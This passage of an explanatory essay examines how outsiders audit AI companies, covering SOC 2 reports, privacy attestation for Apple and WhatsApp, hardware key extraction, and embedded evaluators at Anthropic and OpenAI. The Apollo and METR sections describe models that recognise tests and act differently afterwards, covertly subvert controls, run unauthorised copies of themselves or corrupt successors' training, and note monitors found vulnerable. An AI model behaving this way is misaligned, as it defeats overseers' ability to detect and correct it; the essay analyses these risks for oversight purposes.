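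The opinion also doesn't cover the whole service. EY did not examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres, and it gave no opinion on Apple's wider management of cybersecurity risk or on the integrity of its AI services. Apple's description of the system leaves out customers' devices and any requests that go to ChatGPT. EY is open about these limits and requires most outside readers to agree that they "may not rely on the Report". But someone who hears only that PCC received a clean opinion could easily conclude that an auditor had found the whole service secure.

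A flaw made public on May 18, 2026 shows why that would be a mistake. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker with a privileged position on the network could have obtained sensitive information. The record lists every version of the PCC server software before the fix as affected, so the flaw almost certainly existed during the period EY examined. ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000, and that the flaw exposed operating data but not users' prompts or the answers. This doesn't contradict EY, which judged whether Apple's controls worked, not whether an attacker could find a bug.

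### Allegations of fabricated reports

A narrow scope can mislead readers even when the auditor is honest, but fabricated evidence is much worse. In March 2026 the anonymous whistleblower DeepDelver, in *Delve* (2026), accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of faking evidence and writing the conclusions for audit firms that then simply signed them. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, with the same grammatical errors and a different company name. All 259 of the Type II reports claimed that no security incidents had occurred. Delve denied generating the reports, according to Development Corporate, a business website.

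The shared wording is suspicious but not conclusive, because honest auditors also use templates. The absence of incidents may also be less remarkable if the reports counted only serious ones. The most damaging allegation is that the conclusions were written before clients had described their companies, which would mean they did not come from real testing. If true, those reports are not even evidence that the controls existed.

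IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable. In *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG, which sells such audits, advises customers to evaluate a report's scope, the rigour of its testing and its findings. The law firm could first check that the system description matches the product it is buying, and then ask the auditor which tests it performed itself.

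### What an AI company has to protect

A translation company could obtain a flawless SOC 2 report on its customer website while its model sat on a research server outside the scope. For an AI company, the scope needs to include at least these assets and activities:

- **Model weights.** A thief could run them without the developer's safeguards.
- **Training data.** It may contain personal or licensed material, and an intruder who alters it can change how the model behaves.
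- **User conversations.** People tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' plans.
- **Internal use of models.** Staff may use a model months before its release, sometimes with fewer restrictions and with access to the company's own code.

Brundage and colleagues include information security and internal deployment in their proposed audits because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They also recommend auditing the whole company, since an auditor who examines only one component can easily misjudge the overall risk. The auditor should first find every copy of the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, and an audit limited to the data centre would miss those copies.

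SOC 2 does not specify how capable an attacker the controls should stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, supplied criteria for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system should be able to withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
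| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state agencies, in a routine operation |
| SL5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority |

The levels make a developer's claim that its weights are secure specific enough for an auditor to examine. The RAND team identified 38 distinct attack vectors and estimated how feasible each would be for each kind of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. If a developer claims SL3, the auditor can ask what would stop each attack open to a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.

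Penetration testers can imitate attackers fairly well at the lower security levels but not at SL5, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes opponents with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. An auditor assessing an SL5 claim therefore has to rely mostly on reviewing the design, and the standard is still in its first revision.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind a model, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. Some of this know-how is harder to protect than weights. A thief has to copy a very large file to steal the weights, but could learn a valuable training method from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Checks on network traffic that might catch the copying of weights would not help in those cases.

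### Promises about users' data

Many privacy promises include no epsilon or other number. The translation company might promise to delete every contract after 30 days and never to train on customers' texts. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, researchers generally cannot verify a cloud AI service's statement that it does not log certain data. The provider may also break such a promise by accident. Apple's example is a machine at the edge of the network that records thousands of requests while engineers are troubleshooting.

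An auditor with inside access can test both promises more thoroughly. To test the deletion promise, the auditor could upload marked contracts through an ordinary account, wait 31 days and then search for them in the databases, backups, error logs and suppliers' systems. To test the training promise, the auditor could check which programs have permission to read customers' files and examine the records of what each training run read. Even if no marked contract turns up, copies may remain in storage that nobody told the auditor about.

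The privacy assessments of Facebook show what can go wrong when an auditor depends on the company to describe its own practices. On July 27, 2012, after a settlement over Facebook's privacy practices, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an order requiring the company to undergo an outside assessment every two years. The order also prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how far it made users' information accessible to third parties, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *FOIA Cases*. The first assessment appears to have involved substantial work. In a text accompanying it, Facebook (2013) described fifteen weeks of on-site work and more than 65 meetings.

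Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016. Estimates of the number of people affected later reached 87 million. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the period from February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017, which overlaps with the harvesting by at least ten months. PwC's report concluded that the controls were working well enough to provide "reasonable assurance". 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook's privacy protections a pass* dates the report to April 12, 2017. According to CBS News, Facebook's executives learned of the problem in December 2015, but CBS could not tell from the redacted report whether they informed PwC.

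In the passage reproduced in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", which was Facebook's own description, and wrote that Facebook had identified the foreseeable risks. PwC tested controls, but if Facebook's description lacked an adequate control over what app developers did with data, PwC could have tested every control listed and still missed the problem. The public version of PwC's report is too heavily redacted to show whether this happened.

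The US government later took a very different view of the same programme. According to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*, the government's 2019 complaint alleged that Facebook had misrepresented both users' control over their data and what it made available to third parties, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations.

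The new order also changed the assessments, which must now be based on the assessor's own fact-gathering and sampling (FTC, 2019). An article on the legal site JD Supra describes limits on relying on management's assertions. Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC has to approve the choice, and the assessor meets a committee of independent directors without management present.

These changes address the weakness in the 2017 opinion, although an assessor could already be critical under the old rules. PwC's next assessment, covering 2017 to 2019, found that Facebook had mismanaged employees' privacy training and had not properly vetted new products, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* (2019). The scandal was public by then, which may have helped PwC decide what to examine.

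### How a phone can check a server

Remote attestation reduces the need to take a company's word for what its servers do. It is a signed statement from a processor about exactly which software it is running. In PCC it works roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes a fingerprint, or measurement, of each software release in a public log. It can add entries, but it cannot remove one without detection. It also publishes the software itself for researchers to examine.
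2. When a PCC server starts, its security hardware measures the software and allows only code that Apple has signed to run.
3. The server sends the user's device a signed statement containing the measurement, along with an encryption key.
4. The device looks for the measurement in the log. If it finds a match, it encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

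Outsiders can then examine a promise not to keep prompts in two parts. The user's device checks that the server runs a particular release, and researchers check that this release deletes prompts. To make deletion easier to confirm, Apple built the software without remote login for engineers or general-purpose logging, and made anything left on the data disk unreadable after each restart. A relay run by another company also hides the user's internet address from Apple.

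WhatsApp's Private Processing uses the same idea to summarise messages. Encryption normally prevents WhatsApp's owner, Meta, from reading messages, but a model can only summarise them in unencrypted form. The phone therefore sends them to a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that should keep out even the server's owner. Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets out Meta's own requirement that any attempt to change the privacy guarantee must either shut the system down or become publicly discoverable.

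### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before launch, and both found ways around that requirement. Trail of Bits' review took 12 weeks of work and identified 28 issues, eight of them high severity, according to its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025). The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that several of the serious issues would have left the attestation looking valid.

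In one case, the server loaded some settings after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used a setting to load extra code that copied every message, and users' phones would not have detected it. In another, the server accepted unmeasured data about what hardware was attached, so an attacker could have faked a device with access to protected memory. The phone also relied on the processor's firmware to report which security updates it had, even though compromised firmware could report these falsely.

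The attestation also lacked a freshness check. An attacker who broke into a server once could have saved its signed statement and encryption keys, set up a fake server elsewhere and shown the old statement to every phone that connected. Meta fixed this by tying each statement to a random value from the phone. Before launch it fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave reasons for each.

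The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the review and relied mainly on reading source code. Its report, *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 findings. One was that an attacker could have kept using an old version of the server software with known flaws. Another was that Meta supplied a key that phones used to hide their users' identities, and could have sent malicious versions of it. Meta fixed both problems. NCC Group also confirmed from the source code that the servers did not keep messages after processing them.

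The two firms' lists differ, perhaps partly because they saw different versions of the code. The difference also supports the NCC team's warning that no review of this kind can be exhaustive. The team did not review the companies that run the relay and the public log, and the software may have changed before launch. The team concludes that users still have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys, and not to hide malicious behaviour in the parts that are not open source or collude with those companies.

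Apple's system has been examined more independently, by researchers without inside access. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and sent their own requests to PCC. They confirmed that the devices use the published protocol and that answers did not depend on earlier requests. The second finding is consistent with PCC storing nothing, but a server that secretly kept copies would behave the same way.

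The team also found departures from Apple's documentation. A device attaches a "one-time" token to each request to show that it may use the service, but the team could use the same token two to five times. PCC also accepted a second, longer-lived token with a blank signature, although Apple's published source code includes a signature check. Neither fault exposed anyone's prompts, but an auditor who read only the published source would have wrongly concluded that the live service verifies this signature.

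Reproducible builds would narrow this gap by letting a researcher compile the published source and get exactly the program that the company runs. Dittmar and colleagues note that PCC does not offer them, so researchers have to work backwards from compiled programs, as Tang and colleagues did with macOS. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on reproducibility but has not fully achieved it.

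### Trust in the hardware

Attestation also depends on the secret key that signs the statement. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a key from an Intel server with all its security updates. They used second-hand parts and simple soldering irons to build a device that sits between the processor and its memory. They spent less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

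The device could read only encrypted data, but the same data at the same place in memory always encrypts to the same result. The team worked out the key by watching for repeats. They could then sign false statements for any computer, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They also extracted keys from a protected area on AMD's newest server processors. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these out of scope, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

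Bakos Lang and colleagues judged physical attacks on WhatsApp's Private Processing system improbable, provided that phones accept only processors that Meta owns. That would stop an outsider from using a tampered server. But Meta has physical access to its own data centres, and the system should keep Meta out too. Users therefore still have to trust Meta not to tamper with its own machines.

Apple designs its own PCC chips and issues the certificates for them. In a comment based only on Apple's announcement, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple addresses this partly through procedures. It takes high-resolution images of server components during manufacturing, and an outside observer monitors later checks in the data centre.

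In 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation for any component that could leak user data will depend on at least two independent manufacturers, and a public ledger will list all the hardware. A stolen Intel key alone should then not be enough to forge the attestation. However, Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview over the summer.

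Even with these weaknesses, attestation is much better than a promise alone. A company that wanted to secretly store users' prompts would have to attack its own hardware or hide the change in software that researchers can inspect, instead of simply turning on logging.

### Auditors as targets

Giving an auditor access to a developer's secrets creates another place from which they can be stolen. In a February 2026 post, METR, which evaluates unreleased models, described security measures such as strong authentication, preapproved devices and codenames for unreleased models. It also mentioned a SOC 2 Type I certification. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys a month later.

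METR (2026) later explained that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login page. The attackers apparently found the site by searching new web addresses for AI-related words, then asked an agent for its key. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 of credits for public models. METR was slow to notice because its experiments use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

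In May a more determined group, apparently motivated by money, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. METR had accidentally left open a way to query unpublished evaluation data, some of it from sensitive models. The attackers tried that entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or obtained anything private. An independent researcher did discover the flaw, and METR paid them a reward.

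METR and its security consultants believe that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. METR's policy of keeping such information separate probably helped, since the researcher whose server the attackers broke into had no access to it. But the Type I certification could show only that METR had suitable controls on a particular date, not that staff would follow them a month later or that a personal server outside METR's infrastructure was safe. Before sharing weights or confidential records with an auditor, a developer should ask for evidence that the auditor's controls work over time and can withstand the attackers likely to target that material. Without such evidence, the auditor should examine the material on the developer's premises.

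## Safety testing of advanced models

Developers test their most capable models for serious dangers, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or would covertly work against the developer's own controls. A developer that reports having "tested the model for safety" is making several claims, and an outsider with only the finished model can check few of them.

### What the claim contains

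Spelled out, the developer is claiming that:

1. it ran the tests;
2. it ran them on the version of the model now in use;
3. it ran them early enough to act on the results;
4. its testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do;
5. its conclusion follows from the results.

Repeating the safety tests on the finished model shows how it behaves today, but not whether or when the developer ran them. An outsider needs technical proof to confirm which version the developer tested.

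It is easier for an outsider to show that a developer tested its model too weakly than to confirm that it tested hard enough. Suppose the developer reports that its model completes 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If an outsider gives the same model better tools and it completes 40 percent, the developer did not bring out its full ability. If the outsider gets only 15 percent, perhaps neither of them tried hard enough. The outsider can also refute the developer's conclusion by getting the model to do something the developer said it could not do. But testing the model cannot reveal whether the developer left any test results out of its report.

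Even an evaluator with early access may get most of its evidence from the developer. In its summary of pre-release work on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) says it relied mainly on its own background research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests over ten business days, during which it could read the model's reasoning. It was not paid for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR calls the assessment preliminary, but someone who saw its name in Anthropic's documentation could easily assume that it had measured most of the results itself.

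### Apollo Research's case for evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the developer's organization, with employee-level access. It starts from three limits of testing a model shortly before release.

The first is timing, because developers use models internally long before the public can, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. A model that has escaped its developer's control could run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo points to a recent incident, involving the AI model host Hugging Face, that arose too early in development for a pre-release test to catch. This is a good reason to test earlier, though a developer's own staff could do that too.

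Risk also depends on the procedures around a model. Two companies could run identical models, where one monitors every internal use and has a plan for responding to alarms, and the other does neither. Testing the models would not reveal this difference, so an auditor would need to see the monitoring records and find out what staff did when an alarm went off.

Apollo's remaining premise is that models can often recognise tests. In an earlier post, Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. For this reason, Apollo wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to models' internals. Records of ordinary internal use should also help because those situations were not set up as tests, although a model might still mistake them for tests.

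Apollo Research's case for embedded outsiders also depends on the claim that the necessary evidence is confidential and the public has no particular reason to trust a developer's own summary of it. Apollo proposes that an independent body review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. Such a body could also build expertise in detecting deception and use it at several developers, provided that they all accept such reviews. The case for independent review is the weakest part of the argument, because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it was working to become an embedded evaluator when it made the case.

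To make the evaluators' task specific, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert them.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
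- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An evaluator can try to refute each of these claims. A single logged attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. But a log with no attempts supports that claim only if the monitoring covered everything and the model's reasoning was legible enough to reveal an attempt.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

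### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried something close to this at Anthropic and published the results on November 5, 2026. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and by how much. This matters for safety because models that improve their successors ever faster could advance beyond the company's ability to understand and control them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for this acceleration. Anthropic crosses it when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

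Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and employees' use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models), most of which METR used to analyse data.

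Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR described its access to internal data as "unprecedented". But METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

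The figure depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, which would make the recent acceleration look larger, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer program or another model can grade. The effect on messier work is less certain.

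METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. So even if METR is right on both points, it is debatable whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of doubled progress "due to AI".

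The visit still produced evidence that tests of released models could not. The scores of newer, unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that this was what had happened.

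### One risk report, two versions

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's public claims. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research and gave METR a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

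*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which gave different impressions of how close AI was to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

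The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side the true value was on. Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". An outsider with only the finished model and the published report could not have discovered this.

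METR had been more critical of the previous report, which Anthropic published in February. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was little use as evidence of overall risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

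### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of the missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

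Secrecy had been much less of a problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment covered the speed and methods of Anthropic's research, which competitors would especially like to know about.

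Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that might help its competitors move faster. The reason is plausible, since publishing how a company doubled its pace would help others do the same. It is also a safety argument of sorts, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. However, the same reasoning could justify hiding almost anything informative about how a leading developer works.

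A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

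The letter does not explain why the committee could not read the material in confidence, as METR's staff did. The committee is not a competitor, although its members are politicians and might be more likely than METR to leak. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should see the full report and supports a proposal that it issue a subpoena.

Another option is to publish the evidence later. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would let companies redact findings to protect critical intellectual property, but only for a limited time. That could suit this case, because a research method tends to lose its commercial value as competitors catch up, and readers could still use the old evidence to judge whether METR was right.

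### What a reader can still conclude

The published figures point to some acceleration, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above one. They do not show whether the rate has doubled, because the main confidence interval includes values below and above two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold. That is plausible but not certain on the public evidence. In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

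Readers have even less evidence about the role of AI, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anyone who accepts the 80 percent figure is relying on METR's judgement.

Cotra shows how an outsider can test whether the headline figure is consistent with other information. Suppose that models used to improve by three units a year, two from better methods and one from more computing power. If the total doubles to six while computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

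Better methods depend on both researchers' work and the computing power for their experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to grow by the square of the improvement, so a two- to threefold improvement takes four to nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find, so the work may have to grow perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

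The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation depends on a very simple model of research and the figure of twelve comes from the kind of self-reporting that METR had criticised in its review of the February report.

Guessing what the missing evidence shows is also risky. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and reports that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it saw a stronger case than it could publish, which goes further than METR's own description.

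Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions carries some weight, because the company has seen all the evidence. It would carry more if the conclusions were clearly against Anthropic's interests. Rapid progress worries regulators but may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out.

### METR's dependence on the company

METR's independence matters more than usual if readers have to take its word for so much. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison. Banks cannot opt out of supervision, and their supervisors are backed by the state, but Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

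Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks. That is little time to assess a company's whole research programme, given that NCC Group spent 23 person-weeks reviewing a single WhatsApp feature.

Gyges's third complaint is about METR's funding. The organisation refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges believes are worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a programme at RAND, funded by a charity whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the charity always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

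METR discloses much of this. It states on its website that it is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. In the November report, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

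These disclosures make it hard to accuse METR of hiding its ties, but the ties remain. The rule on donations would still allow a grant from a charity funded by investors. METR also uses free tokens throughout its research, which would be harder without them.

METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence. It concluded that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion and that the next understated the acceleration. An evaluator eager to please would probably have avoided both judgements. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Midway through the visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR could report the cancellation but could not insist on the check. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also noted that criticising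 redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Paying evaluators would not solve this problem. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would prevent any single developer from punishing an evaluator by cutting its income, but a developer could still end the evaluator's access unless the law required it to admit an auditor.

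### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI has divided the work among four organisations and given each a narrower question than METR had at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms OpenAI announced in November. One of the four is Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they run.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
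| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements |

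Apollo's project follows its four claims about subversion almost word for word. In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models and intermediate versions, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and behaviour that its monitors have flagged. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run it has agreed on with OpenAI. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.

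Goodfire's project is less like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. The written terms protect Apollo a little better than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. The difference may be small in practice, because most evidence about how a company trains its models is confidential.

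A stricter rule covers conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline, but no document records this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule guards against mistaken memories, but it gives OpenAI influence over the kind of evidence that is least likely to be written down.

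In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more, including the same access for evaluators as a company's highly privileged employees, candid one-to-one conversations with staff, direct communication with the board, and protection from retaliation for unflattering findings. OpenAI does well on another of the Forum's conditions, that companies embed several organisations with different expertise, but the scopes it has agreed give evaluators less access than the letter calls for, as did METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but he and NPR both think it falls short of what Altman promised.

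### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An accurate finding does little for safety if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they picked out 211 that identified a possible safety hazard in a particular company's models or conduct, and judged 179 of these to be significant risks.

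The team found no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. An adequate response was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The team also documented an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

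The 86 percent may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to avoid acknowledging a warning publicly, since doing so may help attackers or invite lawsuits. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14 percent, but outsiders cannot tell how much higher.

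The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes would make companies' responses more consistent.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recently spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI announced that it had patched those that affected the system in actual use, but METR has not verified this. To do so, METR would need to repeat the attacks on the patched system and try new ones, in case the patches block only the attacks OpenAI already knows about.

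## Testing for bias and other ethical problems

A company that describes its hiring software as "tested for bias" may mean only that someone calculated how often the software recommended men and women. An auditor can check that calculation, but whether the result is fair also depends on the chosen standard of fairness. Readers can easily mistake certification of the calculation for approval of the standard, so an audit report should state which one the auditor is certifying.

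### Why a correct measurement cannot settle fairness

Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the auditor later learns which applicants could have done the job. The last column shows the results if the vendor adjusts the tool for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 30 | 30 |
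| Recommended | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| Recommended and able | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Share of recommended applicants who are able | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Share of able applicants recommended | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unable applicants recommended | 20% | 9% | 20% |

Before the adjustment, recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and able applicants in each group have the same chance of getting one. But the tool recommends unable applicants more often in group A (10 of 50) than in group B (6 of 70). The adjustment removes that gap by recommending eight more unable applicants from group B. Recommendations for group B are then right only 63 percent of the time, and employers may learn to trust them less.

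Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the tool's predictions become perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and showed that several fairness criteria cannot all hold when reoffending rates differ between groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

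- Calibration: of the applicants who score 0.7, for example, 70 percent are able, whichever group they belong to.
- Balance for able applicants: their average score, *x*, is the same in both groups.
- Balance for unable applicants: their average score, *y*, is also the same in both groups.

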